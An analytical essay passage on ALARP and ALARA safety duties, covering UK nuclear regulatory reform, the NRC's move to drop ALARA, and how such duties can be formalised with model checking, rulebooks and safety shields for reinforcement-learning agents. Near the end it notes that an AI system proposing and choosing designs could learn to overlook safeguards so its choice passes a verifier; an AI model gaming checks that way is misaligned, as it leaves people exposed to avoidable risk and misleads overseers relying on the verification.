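The UK government accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in principle, but in March 2026 it left the main question in Recommendation 6 open. It asked an expert panel to consider whether ONR should treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there were compelling reasons not to. The panel would also compare British nuclear regulation with practice abroad and in other dangerous British industries. The government told the panel not to reconsider the legal dose limits, the standard model of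 radiation risk, or the numerical boundaries that HSE uses for other industries.

In response to Recommendation 8, ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for nuclear employers. Their response reverses the test, describing it as whether the benefit of a measure is grossly disproportionate to its cost. That mistake may support the case for a written definition. Ministers said they would first consult industry and trade unions so that the change would not weaken protection. A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament also promised to clarify proportionality "without reducing protections for workers or the public".

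The government will find it difficult to keep that promise and also save much money by changing the test. If the factor in the example falls from 3 to 1, the company can build A instead of C, and the expected number of deaths over 40 years rises from 0.04 to 0.4. If the new definition still requires C, nothing changes for this company. The government can do both only where firms now spend more than the old test requires, as Hitachi-GE apparently did. In those cases, better guidance and more confident firms might save the money without a change in the law.

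Ministers also plan to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), a commentary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, is more sceptical on this point. It examines how far the reforms would change the legal structure of nuclear safety, and what harm they might do to administrative law and the independence of regulators. An inspector whose employer also considers growth may find it harder to ask for D, even when D costs little. Supporters can reply that ministers, not inspectors, are accountable for such trade-offs.

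The expert panel was due to report by June 2026, but on 27 July ONR was still waiting for its findings. Wangmo reported on 30 September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The consultation on gross disproportion was due by the summer, and the government intended to finalise any changes before the end of 2026.

A second panel with a similar name had met by July. According to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026), Lord Vallance chairs this panel, which will meet every three months to oversee the whole programme. It does not decide how much risk is tolerable.

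### Regulatory Focus Levels

ONR proposed new numbers without waiting for the expert panel. In the consultation document for its revised safety assessment principles, ONR (2026) proposed replacing the 2014 Basic Safety Objectives with "Regulatory Focus Levels" and raising several of them.

| Dose | Objective in 2014 | Focus level in the July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who does not work directly with radiation, per year | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
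| Anyone off the site, per year | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv |
| Anyone on the site, in a fault | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| Anyone off the site, in a fault | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv |

Under the 2014 principles, inspectors did not need to look for further improvements once a plant reached an objective. Under the draft, they "should not seek additional safety improvements" once the plant meets a focus level. ONR says the levels are not targets for operators, who may choose their own measures. The legal duty to restrict exposure so far as is reasonably practicable still applies below those levels. If D becomes cheap when the plant is already below the focus level, the company must still build it, but the inspector should not ask for it.

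The new name addresses Fingleton's complaint that firms treated the objectives as levels they had to reach. The name alone may not change much, because a firm that finds it cheaper to satisfy an inspector than to argue will still aim for the level that ends the inspector's questions. But a public dose of 0.1 mSv should be easier to reach than 0.02 mSv, so treating the higher level as a target would waste less money.

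ONR derived the old figure of 0.02 mSv from HSE's one in a million. It chose the new figure of 0.1 mSv after considering how accurately anyone can measure doses in practice, the doses that people near nuclear sites might receive, and what modern designs achieve. If radiation raises the chance of death by 5% per sievert, 0.1 mSv a year carries a yearly risk of 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 5 in a million.

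That is five times HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk, which the government has said it will not move. If a person's yearly risk were 3 in a million, HSE would expect firms to keep reducing it, but ONR's inspectors would not ask them to. ONR might reply that inspectors use the focus level only to decide where to spend their time. Its 2014 objectives for employees were also above one in a million on the same assumption.

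The change gives up more safety when more people receive the extra dose. If someone's yearly dose rises from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv, their yearly risk rises by 4 in a million. At £2 million per death, avoiding that risk is worth £8 a year. For 100 people over 60 years, it is worth £48,000, which would not pay for much engineering even if multiplied by 10. For 10,000 people it is worth £4.8 million. The ALARP test would allow far more spending in the second case, but the focus level is the same in both because it depends only on the dose to one person. In practice, few people are likely to live close enough to receive the highest dose.

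The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR aims to publish the final principles in December. It also intends to update the risk figures after the expert panel reports, so the new levels may not last. A separate ONR policy on good practice, published on the same day as Wangmo's report, emphasises that good practice is a regulator's concept that the law does not prescribe. The policy lets inspectors draw on standards from other industries, which may slow the ratchet that Fingleton described.

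### The American retreat from ALARA

The United States is going further, at least on radiation. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to complete a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, according to K&L Gates. Fingleton read the order as a sign that the country meant to move away from ALARA and the model of radiation risk it is based on. By July 2026 the NRC had proposed a rule to end ALARA.

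American regulations define ALARA as making "every reasonable effort" to keep doses as far below the limits as is practical, taking account of technology and the economics of improvements. The duty therefore allows for cost, but it has no disproportion factor.

The energy writer Alex Epstein supports ending ALARA. In *To unleash nuclear, the NRC must reject LNT, not just ALARA*, he says that in practice it has come to mean any reduction that is technically possible, with little regard for cost. He reports that the NRC would instead let operators weigh the benefit of going below the dose limit against the expense. The new rule would work like a disproportion factor of 1 if operators had to adopt every measure worth its cost, but the dose limit would become an allowance if they only had to consider those measures.

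Critics worry about the second possibility. Pappas (2026) warns in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. ABC News (2026) notes in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the principle has kept Americans' exposure down for 50 years and that other countries have adopted it. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* that in late August the NRC was still preparing to abandon it.

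Epstein cites an NRC estimate that the proposed rule would save the whole industry only about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of that went to power reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year. Yet he also says that ALARA makes developers spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a single plant. Both could be true if the NRC's estimate leaves out plants that nobody has designed yet, or if developers would need most of the shielding anyway to meet the dose limit. Otherwise, either the duty costs much less than its opponents think or the proposed rule would remove little of it.

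The British draft is more cautious. It tells inspectors to stop pressing for reductions at a tenth of the 1 mSv limit for the public, but operators still have a legal duty to reduce risk below that level. The American limit for the public is also 1 mSv, and if the new rule lets operators ignore the results of weighing costs, they will have no further duty once doses are below that limit.

If the NRC does end ALARA, it will also provide missing evidence on whether firms use up permitted risk. If nuclear workers' measured doses rise towards the limits over the next decade, the duty was probably keeping them low, but if doses stay where they are, owners must have had other reasons for limiting them.

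### Low-dose science and the duty

Much of the American argument is about whether small doses of radiation are harmful. The usual assumption is the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, under which each extra millisievert adds the same chance of a fatal cancer, however small the total dose. High doses clearly cause cancer, but at low doses any extra cases are hard to distinguish from cancers with other causes, so critics of LNT can argue that radiation is harmless below some threshold. The ICRP admits that the effects are uncertain but still supports using the model to protect the public.

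Someone can reject LNT and still accept ALARP. On the LNT model, Hitachi-GE's filters would prevent 0.003 deaths in the earlier example. At HSE's £1,336,800 per death, that is worth about £4,000, which would justify spending up to £40,000 with a factor of 10. The ICRP discourages adding up tiny doses to estimate a number of deaths, because the model is so uncertain at such doses. If doses that small are harmless, the filters have no benefit, and the existing duty would let the company leave them out even with the factor of 10. Someone who gives LNT an even chance of being right can halve the benefit to £2,000 and apply the same test.

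Accepting LNT does not settle how far the duty should go, either. A person can believe every millisievert carries some risk and still think inspectors should ignore the smallest risks, because their time is limited or the country needs the electricity. ONR's draft is consistent with that view.

The two questions also require different kinds of evidence. Epstein opposes keeping LNT and wants to raise the dose limit as much as 50-fold. If that means 50 mSv a year for the public, the yearly risk of death under LNT would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400, which is 25 times the British limit for the public. If he is right about the threshold, the risk would be zero. Resolving a difference that large will take better evidence about cancer rather than a different disproportion factor.

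The British government tried to keep the questions separate by leaving LNT and the legal limits alone. But when it complained that 0.02 mSv is overly cautious, it compared that figure with the 2.6 mSv that an average person receives each year from all sources. Such comparisons are persuasive partly because people doubt that ordinary background radiation is dangerous. By Fingleton's figures, people in Cornwall receive 8.3 mSv a year, mostly because of natural radon gas, against a national average of 2.7. Moving there from an average place would add 5.6 mSv a year, or 280 times the old 0.02 mSv objective. Under LNT, that adds a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,600, so either Cornwall's radon is a serious hazard or LNT overstates the risk. In either case, a nuclear operator can't use the comparison to decide whether its next filter is worth the price.

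Most industries with an ALARP duty do not face this scientific uncertainty about low doses. Nobody doubts that an explosion can kill 100 people, and the company with four designs would face the same choice even if scientists had answered every question about low doses.

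## Writing the duty as a formal specification

Writing the British duty as a formula would let a program choose between designs as the duty requires. No court has fixed the disproportion factor, but once someone chooses a value for it, the rest of the duty takes two lines to write.

Let R(a) be the risk of design a and C(a) its cost. Let L be the risk limit and v the money value of removing one unit of risk. Let g be the disproportion factor, which for now is a positive constant. Design a complies if:

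1. R(a) ≤ L, and
2. no available design a′ has both R(a′) < R(a) and C(a′) − C(a) ≤ g·v·(R(a) − R(a′)).

The first condition is the ceiling. Under the second, a firm cannot keep a design if a safer one would add a cost of at most g times the value of the risk removed.

A firm can check the first condition by looking at one design, but it needs a list of alternatives to check the second. ONR expects operators to consider partial measures and combinations of measures, so the list can be long. If a designer can include or leave out each of 20 safeguards, there are 2²⁰ designs, or about a million. A computer can compare a million designs quickly, but somebody has to supply a complete list and accurate figures.

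Take the gas heaters again, with a limit of one in a million and a factor of 3. With two users, 15 years of use and £2 million per death, cutting the yearly risk by one in a million is worth £60. Suppose the firm can now also make a heater with three sensors.

| Design | Yearly risk | Cost | Value of the risk | Cost + 3 × value of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | 4 in a million | £180 | £240 | £900 |
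| One sensor | 0.9 in a million | £200 | £54 | £362 |
| Two sensors | 0.2 in a million | £204 | £12 | £240 |
| Three sensors | 0.1 in a million | £260 | £6 | £278 |

The heater with no sensor is over the limit. The heater with one sensor fails the second condition, because a second sensor costs £4 and removes £42 of risk. The heater with two sensors complies, because a third would cost £56 and remove only £6 of risk. The heater with three sensors also complies, because nothing safer is available.

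### The cheapest design that complies

The last column of the table predicts the firm's choice. If we move the terms of the second condition around, it becomes

C(a′) + g·v·R(a′) ≤ C(a) + g·v·R(a).

Call C + g·v·R a design's total. The second condition then requires every safer design to have a higher total than a. Suppose the list of designs is finite and at least one is within the limit L. Let a* be the design within L with the lowest total, or the one with the lowest risk if several tie. The proof has three steps.

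1. The design a* complies. Any safer design is also within L, so its total cannot be lower than that of a*. The totals cannot be equal either, because a* has the lowest risk among designs that tie.
2. No riskier design complies. If b is within L and riskier than a*, then a* is a safer design whose total is no higher than b's, so b fails the second condition.
3. No cheaper design complies. By step 2, a compliant design b has R(b) ≤ R(a*). Its total is at least that of a*, so C(b) − C(a*) ≥ g·v·(R(a*) − R(b)) ≥ 0.

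So a* is both the cheapest and the riskiest compliant design. A program that looks for the cheapest heater meeting this specification will fit two sensors and no more. Writing the duty into the specification does not stop an optimiser from choosing the riskiest design permitted.

But the edge now depends on what safety costs. If the price of the third sensor falls from £56 to £10, the total for three sensors falls to £232. The heater with two sensors no longer complies, so the program must fit the third. If sensors became much more expensive, the edge would move back up, but never above L.

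The proof also means that developers don't have to compare every pair of designs. They can have the program minimise C + g·v·R within the limit, and it will select the same design. For the company with four plant designs, design C has the lowest total when the factor is 3.

Different values of the factor g represent different legal positions. When g is 0, a firm must accept only those improvements that cost nothing extra, so the limit is almost a pure allowance. When g is 1, the rule is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. As g increases without bound, only the safest design complies.

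The specification can also include good practice. A firm may depart from good practice only if the alternative is at least as effective, so if a heater built to good practice has risk R₀, the firm's design must have R(a) ≤ R₀. The proof still holds if we replace L with the smaller of L and R₀.

### A factor that rises with risk

British regulators prefer the factor in the second condition to rise with the risk of the firm's starting design. If it does, the result also depends on that design.

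Suppose the factor is 10 for a plant whose expected harm is above £50,000, and 2 for any other plant. The basic plant has an expected harm of £51,000. A small adjustment costing £5,000 would bring that down to £49,000, and a complete rebuild costing £300,000 would bring it down to £10,000.

Starting from the basic plant, the rebuild costs £300,000 and removes £41,000 of harm. Ten times that harm is £410,000, which is more than the cost, so the firm must rebuild. Starting from the adjusted plant, the rebuild costs another £295,000 and removes £39,000 of harm. Twice that harm is only £78,000, so the firm may refuse. The firm can therefore avoid the £300,000 rebuild by first spending £5,000 on the adjustment.

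A firm that minimises cost still chooses the riskiest compliant design, which here is the adjusted plant. Of two compliant designs, the riskier must be cheaper, because otherwise the firm would have to replace it with the safer one. But we can no longer use a single total to determine which designs comply.

One fix is to apply weights to expected harm in bands, like income tax rates. The first £50,000 of harm counts double, and only the harm above that counts ten times.

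| Plant | Extra cost | Charge for expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | £0 | £110,000 | £110,000 |
| Adjusted | £5,000 | £98,000 | £103,000 |
| Rebuilt | £300,000 | £20,000 | £320,000 |

The adjusted plant has the lowest total whichever plant the firm starts with, and the proof still works with this charge in place of g·v·R. The firm gains nothing by approaching the rebuild in two steps. However, this consistency means the rebuild is no longer compulsory, even for the basic plant. A regulator who wanted to require the rebuild would have to raise the lower factor to about 8.

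### The formula for radiation protection

Radiation experts wrote down nearly the same rule more than 40 years ago. In its Publication 37, ICRP (1983) interpreted "as low as reasonably achievable" as an instruction to find the level of protection that minimises

X + Y, where Y = α·S,

while every individual's dose stays within the limit. X is the cost of protection and Y the cost of the harm that remains. S is the collective dose, which adds up the doses of everyone exposed and has the unit man-sievert. The constant α is the amount of money that the decision-maker assigns to each man-sievert.

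Suppose 20 people will work for ten years beside a radiation source, and α is $20,000. The shields and their effects are invented, but ICRP used values of α between $10,000 and $20,000 in its own examples.

| Shield | Cost of protection (X) | Collective dose (S) | Cost of harm (α·S) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2 man-sieverts | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 5 cm | $8,000 | 1 | $20,000 | $28,000 |
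| 10 cm | $15,000 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| 15 cm | $22,000 | 0.25 | $5,000 | $27,000 |

Without a shield, each worker receives 10 mSv a year, half of today's British limit, but the formula still requires 10 cm of shielding. ICRP said that operating just below the dose limits "may not be good enough".

ICRP also distinguished this method from cost-effectiveness analysis, which can find the cheapest protection for a given level of exposure. The heater firm did this when it faced only a fixed limit. ICRP thought such an analysis could help rule out some options early but could not determine the right level of protection.

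In the notation used for the heaters, X corresponds to C and α·S to g·v·R. ICRP's formula has no separate disproportion factor, but a regulator who wanted one could use a larger α. At the time, ICRP put the risk of fatal cancer at 1.25% per sievert, so an α of $20,000 amounts to $1.6 million for each death prevented.

The limit applies to each person's dose, but the sum uses the collective dose. A plant might reduce the collective dose by giving all the dangerous work to two fast specialists, who would then exceed the limit. The second condition should therefore compare a design only with alternatives that also keep each person within the limit. With that change, the proof works for collective dose too.

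ICRP had its own way of treating high individual risks more severely. Its fuller formula is

Y = α·S + β·Σ Nⱼ·f(Hⱼ),

where group j contains Nⱼ people who each receive a dose Hⱼ. The function f can rise faster than the dose itself, and β is the price of each unit of this extra harm. Like the charge in slices, the second term makes it worth spending more to protect a few heavily exposed people.

ICRP warned that leaving out an intermediate option can give the wrong answer. In the heater example, if the firm forgets the two-sensor design, it will compare one sensor with three and find that it must spend £60 to remove £48 of risk, when £4 would have removed most of it. If three sensors cost £350 instead of £260, the firm could reject them and stop at one.

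People often object that such formulas put a price on life. ICRP replied that money spent on one safety improvement is not available for another, so every decision about safety implies some value for health, even if nobody states it. A program cannot minimise the sum without a figure for α, so somebody has to state that value.

A stronger objection is that the formula describes only part of the judgement. ICRP called optimisation "basically an intuitive process" that calculation can help. Its task group for *Optimization and Decision Making in Radiological Protection* (1990) originally set out to cover methods other than cost-benefit analysis, then decided to include it as well. ONR says that deciding whether a risk is ALARP is mainly qualitative. The formula is therefore a model of the duty, and a court could still find it incomplete.

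### Limits, stopping rules and single failures in logic

A probability bound is easier to write, because engineers have had a language for it for decades. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) makes statements about how likely a system is to reach a given condition. For the heater, the bound is

P≤0.000001 [ F≤8760 death ].

F means "at some point in the future", and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The formula means that the chance of a death within a year is at most one in a million. A program called a model checker tests the formula against a mathematical model of the heater, in which each state leads to others with known probabilities. If the chance of death is the same every hour, the heater passes when that hourly chance is at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

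Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) write in their survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* that safety requirements usually need only simple formulas of this kind, but that the calculation can still require a lot of computation when the probabilities are very low or the system has many components. A related logic, CSL, handles continuous time and suits failure rates per hour. In an early application, engineers checked two contrasting airbag designs against safety standards and traced the causes of each violation.

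A PCTL formula is true or false of one model, but the second condition compares several designs. A model checker therefore has to calculate the risk of each design before another program compares the results.

A stopping rule has the same parts as ALARP in a different arrangement. If the duty stops at a level b, a design complies when

R(a) ≤ b, **or** no safer design passes the cost test.

ALARP joins its two conditions with "and". Under a stopping rule, an operator that minimises its costs lowers risk as safety gets cheaper, but only until risk reaches b. It then makes no further reductions, even if safety becomes cheaper still.

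Aviation's single-failure rule needs no probabilities at all. Let n be the number of independent faults since take-off. For catastrophes caused by the aircraft's own systems, the rule is

G ( catastrophe → n ≥ 2 ),

where G means "at every moment". In words, no catastrophe happens unless at least two independent faults have happened first. A checker can introduce one fault at a time and look for a route to disaster. With 1,000 components it has 1,000 cases to try, while a check of every pair would involve 499,500.

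An aircraft with only one control rod fails this test. An aircraft with two hydraulic pipes beside the same wheel also fails, but only if the engineers have listed a burst tyre as a single fault that cuts both pipes.

### Computing the trade-off curve

An AI agent makes a series of choices, so we want to assess its policy, which determines its action in each situation. Researchers often model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the chance of every outcome.

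Multi-objective model checking finds the best trade-offs an agent can achieve between several objectives in an MDP. These trade-offs form a Pareto curve, where the agent can improve one objective only by worsening another. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) showed how to approximate the whole curve in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

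Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes (the figures are invented), and each minute of its time costs £1.

| Route | Time | Chance of a collision | Cost per collision avoided, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 6 minutes | 0.10% | |
| Side corridor | 7 minutes | 0.04% | £1,667 |
| Outdoor path | 10 minutes | 0.01% | £10,000 |

If an average collision does £2,000 of harm and the disproportion factor is 3, the robot should spend up to £6,000 to avoid one. It should take the side corridor. The curve also shows that any factor between about 0.8 and 5 gives the same route.

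Now suppose the robot has only a fixed limit of 0.05% and must be as quick as possible. If it takes the main corridor on one trip in six, instead of always taking the side corridor, its average time falls to 6 minutes 50 seconds and its average risk is exactly 0.05%. A limit on average risk therefore lets a program choose at random between options to reach an average risk that no single option has. A gap between options like this kept the heater firm at 0.9 in a million. If the robot minimises C + g·v·R instead, and the limit does not rule out its best route, it gains nothing from randomising, because an average of two totals is never lower than the smaller one.

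*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) gives a method for building the curve from such weighted totals. The computer chooses a weight for each objective and finds the policy with the best weighted sum, which gives one point on the curve. The weights also define a straight line through that point, beyond which no policy can go. The computer repeats this with other weights until the points and lines locate the curve closely enough. On some test problems this was up to 150 times faster than earlier methods. Minimising C + g·v·R is one step of this procedure, with g·v as the weight on risk.

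Recent work extends the method to harder cases. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) estimates the curve for models too large to analyse exhaustively, by sampling policies and simulating them, and puts a statistical confidence band around the result. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) works out trade-off curves for programs that make random choices, where policies may approach a point on the curve without reaching it.

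*Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) adds constrained convex optimisation, which can handle curved objectives as well as weighted sums. This may be the most useful extension for British regulators, because a disproportion factor that rises with risk makes the objective curved: each additional unit of risk counts for more than the last.

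The curve never has dents in an MDP where policies may randomise, but it can in other settings. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) found one in a simulated grid where an agent could walk round a wall or through a hole in it. Weighted sums miss points inside a dent. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) avoids fixed weights by limiting every objective except one, optimising that one, and repeating with different limits. In its driving example, the curve shows how much reducing the risk to a vehicle would increase the risk to a pedestrian.

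### Ranking safety first

A developer who does not want to put a value on risk can rank the objectives instead. Under a lexicographic order, the program compares options on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. If safety comes first, the delivery robot takes the outdoor path.

But exact ties in risk are rare. If somebody adds a one-hour detour with a collision risk of 0.001%, the robot must take the detour on every trip. It would spend £53 of time to prevent £0.78 of expected harm compared with the side corridor. Under ALARP with a factor of 3, the robot could refuse the detour.

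Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed a more flexible version for the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules but may leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a more important one. When all the rules are ranked in a single order with no ties, this becomes a lexicographic order.

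In one example, a car cannot stop before hitting an obstacle but can swerve across a double white line into an empty lane. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car swerves. In another, a collision is unavoidable, and the collision rule measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so the car slows as much as it can. No outcome counts as impossible or forbidden, because the car must still choose something when every option is bad.

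The ranking can be as controversial as a price. In an example from Censi and colleagues, the car gives avoiding collisions that would be its own fault priority over avoiding collisions caused by somebody else. A car that follows this ranking strictly hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle, which seems reasonable, but it would also accept a terrible crash caused by another driver to avoid a trivial one of its own making. Ideally, Censi and colleagues would have national regulations set the priorities after public debate and developers fill in the rest.

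Rulebooks can avoid the problem of the one-hour detour by using a rule that measures only the excess over a threshold. Another rulebook example does this by counting the time a car spends above the speed limit. If the robot's first rule measures how far collision risk exceeds 0.05%, the side corridor, the outdoor path and the detour all score zero, so the second rule, on time, selects the side corridor.

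### Judging an action against the safest one

A shield, like the guardrail described earlier, blocks an agent's dangerous actions. The first shields blocked any action that could ever lead to disaster, which may be nearly every action when outcomes are uncertain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) instead describes a shield that compares each action with the safest one available.

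Before the agent acts, a model checker calculates the lowest chance of disaster that would remain possible after each action. The shield allows an action if

δ × (its risk) ≤ the risk of the safest action.

With δ at 0.5, the agent may choose any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest. If a taxi's safest manoeuvre has a 0.2% chance of ending in a collision, it may choose one with up to a 0.4% chance, and if the safest has a 4% chance, it may choose one with up to 8%. The shield always permits the safest action, so the agent always has at least one available. In tests on the arcade game Pac-Man and simulated warehouse robots, shielded agents learned faster and broke the safety rules less often.

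The limit on the risk this shield permits moves when somebody invents a safer option, as the limit under ALARP does. Unlike ALARP, the shield's test ignores cost. With δ at 0.2, the delivery robot may choose any route up to five times as risky as the outdoor path, so it can use the side corridor. Once the one-hour detour is available, the permitted risk drops to 0.005%, and the robot must take the detour.

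Relative shields also let risk build up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the safest policy has a 10% chance of disaster. Two successive choices can each raise that chance from 10% to 19% if the agent behaves safely afterwards. A shield with δ at 0.5 allows both choices, and an agent that makes both has a 27.1% chance of disaster.

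One of their alternatives, the optimistic shield, gives the agent a budget for extra risk. If the limit is 20% and the safest policy has a risk of 10%, the agent may add 10 percentage points. The shield subtracts the extra risk of each choice from the budget, weighted by the chance of reaching that point, and allows only the safest actions once the budget runs out. This is almost the reverse of ALARP, since the agent may waste its budget on risks it could have avoided for a penny.

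Even so, the budget can fail, because a shield only has information about what actually happens to the agent. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to one of two rooms, in each of which it can either act safely or do something certain to cause harm, and the limit on the risk of harm is 50%. A policy that causes harm in only one room meets the limit, whichever room it is. A shield that allows harm in both rooms permits a 100% risk, but one that blocks it in either room blocks a policy that meets the limit. Heck and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no shield can both guarantee such a limit and allow every policy that meets it. The conflict disappears if the limit is zero.

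More recent shields use absolute thresholds. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees that the probability of harm stays within a chosen limit, even while the agent is learning, provided the model of the dangers is correct. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with models learned from data and uses the highest probability of harm consistent with the data.

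*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its shield allows any action that meets a safety threshold, and if none does, it allows those within a small margin κ of the safest. Suppose the threshold is a 99% chance of staying safe and κ is one percentage point. If the safest available action has a 95% chance, the agent may use any action with at least a 94% chance.

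### Matching the tools to the duties

Each tool suits a different legal duty, and none fits all of them.

| Duty | Rule in formal terms | Closest tool |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation's numerical target | Probability of harm at most δ | PCTL model checking, or a shield with an absolute threshold |
| Aviation's single-failure rule | No catastrophe from one fault | Model checking without probabilities |
| A stopping rule, as in the American safety goals | Risk at most b, or no reasonable improvement left | A threshold shield that falls back on the safest actions |
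| ALARP and ALARA | Lowest C + g·v·R within the limit | Multi-objective model checking |
| Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, read literally | Lowest risk that is technically feasible | A lexicographic order with safety first |
| The European code's preference for state-of-the-art safeguards | Risk close to the best available | A relative shield |

Some of the matches are only approximate. When no action meets the threshold, a threshold shield is stricter than a stopping rule, because it allows only actions that are nearly the safest, however poor they are in other respects. A relative shield differs from the European code in comparing risks rather than safeguards.

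ALARP can also be written as a rulebook, because Censi and colleagues allow a developer to merge two equally ranked rules by adding them with positive weights. The rulebook needs three rules, in this order:

1. the amount by which R exceeds L
2. C + g·v·R
3. R

If any design is within the limit, the first rule removes those that are not. The second keeps those with the lowest total, and the third breaks ties in favour of safety. The result is the design a* in the proof, so existing planning software that accepts ranked objectives could apply the duty.

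The rulebook and the two-line definition differ when every design is over the limit. Under the definition, no design complies, but the rulebook still selects the least dangerous one. ONR expects an operator with an intolerable risk to stop operating unless there is no safer alternative. To make the program do the same, a developer would have to include shutdown as an option with its own risk and cost, since a stopped reactor still needs cooling.

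## What a verifier could and could not check

A verifier can confirm that the heater with two sensors is the right choice only after someone has listed the designs, estimated their risks and costs, and chosen a disproportion factor. A sceptic could object that these tasks are most of what the British duty requires of a firm, and that no formula can do them.

### The argument from judgement

In its October 2025 guide, ONR calls the test of gross disproportion "primarily a qualitative one". Like HSE, it leaves the final decision to the courts, which look at all the circumstances of a case. On this view, a formula can at best predict what a court will find "reasonably practicable". A company could prove that its design had the lowest total for a factor of 3, and a court could still decide that the factor should have been 8, or that the company should have thought of a different design.

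Some circumstances are hard to put into a formula. HSE takes into account a firm's reason for choosing a design, and says it could not reject a design if the essence of the business depended on it. Suppose a firm that puts on firework displays could remove nearly all the danger by using illuminated drones instead. HSE would probably have to ask how to make the fireworks safer rather than require drones. Comparing the options with a program would require deciding whether a drone show is the same business, and people could disagree about that.

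*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* similarly treats decisions about acceptable AI risk as dependent on values and context, and draws on negligence law and European medical device rules to explain what "reasonable" means. It also argues that these decisions need civic legitimacy, which requires guidance or involvement from regulators and a real say for the people affected. A proof can't supply that legitimacy. A program might confirm that a system stays within a limit on missed tumours, but that wouldn't give patients a say in setting the limit.

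This is a good argument against letting a verifier replace the court, but a weaker one against using a verifier beforehand. An engineer deciding on a sensor today can't consult the court either, and has to guess how it would rule. A formula that predicted the ruling about as well would be just as useful, and other people could see its assumptions.

Relying on judgement also has drawbacks. The NRC wants to drop ALARA partly because it thinks the present standards allow "excessive subjectivity" and make assessments too cautious, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). But the NRC also considered and rejected a "go/no-go" system of fixed dose limits, after finding that the evidence did not support a level below which radiation is definitely safe. Its proposal of 15 July 2026 instead calls for a "graded approach to dose management".

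Redmill (2010), in *ALARP Explored*, separates the preparatory work that ALARP requires from the decision about whether a risk is tolerable. Computers can do more of the preparatory work than of the decision, though they can sometimes help with both. Malekzadeh and Bate, in *Making an ALARP Decision of Sufficient Testing*, propose a quantified method for one narrow decision, when to stop testing how long a program might take to respond. Their algorithm helps the tester decide by checking whether the test results are converging. Most ALARP decisions involve many kinds of safeguard and cost, so it helps to consider each input separately.

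### Designs that nobody listed

Suppose the heater firm gives the verifier only two designs, one with no sensor and one with a single sensor. The single-sensor design passes because it is within the limit and nothing on the list is safer. The proof is correct, but the firm has saved £4 per heater by leaving a safer design off the list.

An AI system that both proposes the designs and chooses between them could produce the same result without intending to deceive. If its training rewards cheap designs, it may learn to search in ways that overlook safeguards.

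The best reply is to have someone else search too. A regulator could pay a second team, or the operator of a separate program, for every safer design that passes the cost test. Comparing the second team's list with the firm's also gives a rough estimate of how many safeguards both missed. Suppose the firm lists 20 safeguards, the second team lists 15, and 12 are on both lists. The firm found 12 of the second team's 15, so its search seems to catch about 80% of the safeguards that exist. If its 20 are 80% of the total, the total is about 25. The two lists together contain 23, so about two remain unfound.

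Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. It works only if the searches are independent. Two programs trained on the same engineering textbooks would probably miss the same safeguards, so the estimate would be too low.

A verifier could also check that the firm's list includes every relevant safeguard in a catalogue kept by the regulator. The catalogue would have to be broad because, as Wangmo reported, ONR's September 2026 policy lets inspectors consider sources ranging from approved codes of practice to international ones. This check would reveal the missing second sensor, but not the absence of a safeguard the regulator didn't know about.

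For each item in the catalogue, the firm would have to fit the safeguard or submit evidence that it fails the cost test. If the firm did neither, the verifier would refuse the design. This mirrors the burden of proof in section 40 of the 1974 Act. But refusal is not always safe. An electricity grid controller has to act every second, so its developer would need a fallback for when the verifier refuses, and would have to assess the fallback's risks too.

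### Overstated costs

A verifier can add up the costs a firm reports but can't tell whether the firm reported them honestly. This matters more when the decision is close. The second sensor removes £42 of risk, so at a factor of 3 the heater firm could refuse it only by claiming that it cost more than £126, and anyone with a parts catalogue could show that claim to be false.

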